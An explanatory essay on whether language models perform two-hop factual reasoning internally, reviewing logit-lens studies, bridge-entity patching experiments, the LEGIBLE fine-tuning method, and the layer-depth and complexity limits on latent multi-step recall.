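To test whether the network was finding the bridge too late to use it, Biran and colleagues copied a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier one and let the network continue from there. This gave the network another chance to use the bridge to retrieve the stored fact. Copying produced the right answer for up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong. That figure is an upper limit, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a question as corrected if any pair worked, whereas in normal use nobody knows which pair to choose.

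A readable bridge is also weak evidence of chaining by itself, since the model may not use it. Yang and colleagues found that the bridge was readable more often in the kinds of questions that models answered better, but familiarity with the subject could explain both.

A model may still have taken the intermediate step when the bridge entity can't be read from its hidden states. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, applied the logit lens to 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B knew. The right entity was among the top ten tokens 78% of the time where the model stated a fact, but at most 0.1% of the time at any layer from 8 to 26 where the question only described the entity. Yet changing the hidden state at that point often changed the model's answer, so the second hop must use information that the lens misses.

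*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the hops follow the order of the layers. If the final answer becomes readable before the bridge, the model may have found the answer through a direct association, or it may have used a bridge that the lens couldn't detect. Reading hidden states can't show which happened.

### Replacing the bridge entity

Researchers can get around this problem by changing the intermediate result and leaving the question alone. The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The bridge is Texas and the answer is Austin. The test had these steps:

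1. Find the parts of the network's activity that represent Texas.
2. Run a similar question about Oakland and record the activity that represents California.
3. Run the Dallas question again, but put the activity for California in place of the activity for Texas.
4. See what the model answers.

The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the question still mentioned Dallas. A model merely confused by the change would be unlikely to give that answer. This directly tests mediation, which is whether the facts affect the answer through the intermediate result.

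However, Claude also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Balesni and colleagues describe the finding as real two-hop circuits alongside shortcuts. Inserting California can override such a shortcut, so the experiment shows that the answer can depend on the bridge, but not how much the original answer did. A better test would remove Texas without replacing it and measure how often the model still outputs "Austin".

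The Dallas question is also a particularly clear case. Lindsey and colleagues tried their method for tracing the network's activity on prompts covering many tasks besides two-hop questions, and reported that it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of those prompts.

### How often a replacement works

Shi reports success rates on a larger set of questions, 213 in all, for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each question depends on a fact that was changed in the model. For example, someone's citizenship is changed to Japanese, and the model then has to name the head of state of that person's country.

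After ordinary fine-tuning, the models repeated the new facts 97% to 100% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. They had answered 51% to 54% correctly on the same chains with their original facts. In many of the errors, the models named the bridge, giving "Japan" as the head of state.

Shi then replaced the hidden state at the words describing the country. The new state came from the same model, before the change, reading the sentence "This is about Japan". With questions in fill-in-the-blank form, accuracy rose from between 21% and 28% to these levels:

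| Model | After inserting the correct bridge |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54–55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35–45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45–51% |

The ranges cover different ways of teaching the models the new fact. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. This is good evidence that the second lookup uses the state at those words, because random damage wouldn't correct wrong answers. About half of the answers were still wrong even with the correct bridge.

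In a separate experiment, inserting the bridge in early to middle layers gave 60% to 90% of the accuracy the models reached when the question named the entity. Inserting it in late layers didn't work, which supports the idea in *Hopping Too Late* that a bridge can appear too late to be useful.

Shi used these results to design a training method, LEGIBLE. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model only for producing the right words. LEGIBLE adds a penalty for the distance between two hidden states at one chosen layer:

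penalty = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the state at a description such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the original model's state when it reads "Japan". The method also keeps the states for a few other people unchanged, so the model doesn't start treating everyone as Japanese. Its training data includes no two-hop questions.

LEGIBLE raised accuracy on the 213 questions from 30% to between 62% and 71%. The gain depended on the choice of e. Accuracy was 22% to 23% when Shi set e to the numbers that make the model say "Japan", and 25% to 27% with the numbers that represent the word as input. Balesni and colleagues had tried two training methods based on similar targets, and neither had worked.

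On the test that pairs an invented person with a real entity, LEGIBLE raised Llama 3 8B's score from 17% to 49%. That closed most of the gap to the 67% the model scored when the question named the entity.

Shi's conclusion that the models' reasoning is intact and that fine-tuning just stores facts in the wrong form goes too far. Inserting a perfect bridge into the unchanged models gave 57% to 68% accuracy, although the models knew 86% to 91% of the second facts. The form of the questions may explain some of this difference, but the second lookup probably also fails fairly often. All of the bridges were also entities that the models already knew, so the experiments don't explain the complete failure on facts about Russ, Hay and Showing.

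Shi also did the reverse experiment, restoring the old entity in models trained to have the correct bridge. Accuracy fell from 51–53% to 12–31%. The remaining right answers may have come through a direct route, or other layers and words may still have carried the correct bridge.

### The same tests on causal chains

All of these experiments used facts about things like people, places and numbers. The method would be harder to apply to e-CARE. When Tom holds a copper block over a fire, his fingers get burnt because the copper carries heat to his hand. No single word stands for that intermediate step, and a network could represent it in many ways, so a researcher wouldn't know what to look for or replace.

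A puzzle with named intermediate steps would be more suitable. In the party puzzle by Maasch and colleagues, Xinyu's happiness can affect Yasmin's only through Celine and Daphne. A researcher could replace the model's internal state for "Celine is happy" with the one for "Celine is unhappy" and check whether its prediction for Yasmin changes as the rules require. If the causal rules were invented and learned from separate documents, the model could not rely on recalling what usually causes what. The answers should be open-ended, so that guessing seldom succeeds.

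### What a fixed number of layers allows

A model that answers immediately has to complete the whole chain within a fixed number of layers. If each lookup from memory takes d consecutive layers, a network with D layers can do at most D/d lookups in sequence. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and Shi found that the second hop was still reading the bridge until about layer 24, which leaves few layers for a third hop. A model that writes down the intermediate result can use all its layers again for the next lookup.

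Filler tokens let the network do more calculations in parallel, but they don't add sequential steps, because at each layer a token can use only what lower layers have already computed. Filler raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%, so a shortage of layers can't be the only reason that models fail.

A network can follow longer chains when the facts are in the context, because it can join different parts of a chain at the same time. Suppose the prompt contains the links A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. In one round, the network can combine the first two links into "A leads to C" and the last two into "C leads to E". In the next, it can combine these into "A leads to E". Each round doubles the number of hops covered, so r rounds can in principle cover 2^r. The order of the facts can still make this harder, which may be why repetition helped Opus 4.5 with its tables.

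According to Balesni and colleagues, Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1, can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, even as the input grows. The proof assumes that the transformer also has a fixed number of layers and that the precision of its numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input.

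Suppose that a prompt lists n links in random order and a model must say where a chain of up to n links ends. This is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with very little memory. Unless all of those problems are in TC⁰, which complexity theorists doubt, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer immediately for every n. A network with enough layers can still follow any particular number of hops, such as two, four or 20. Balesni and colleagues note that the practical importance of this limit is unclear for models with more than a hundred layers.

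Designers can also run the same layers several times before the model answers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes such a looped network to fix failed second hops, because a fact stored in one layer becomes available again on the next pass. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI used a similar technique in GPT-6 Astra, and that such models will reveal less of their thinking.

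OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in current leading models, including Astra, is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese article about the dispute. If each lookup takes as many layers as before, doubling the depth would at most double the number of facts a model can recall in sequence, for example from three to six.
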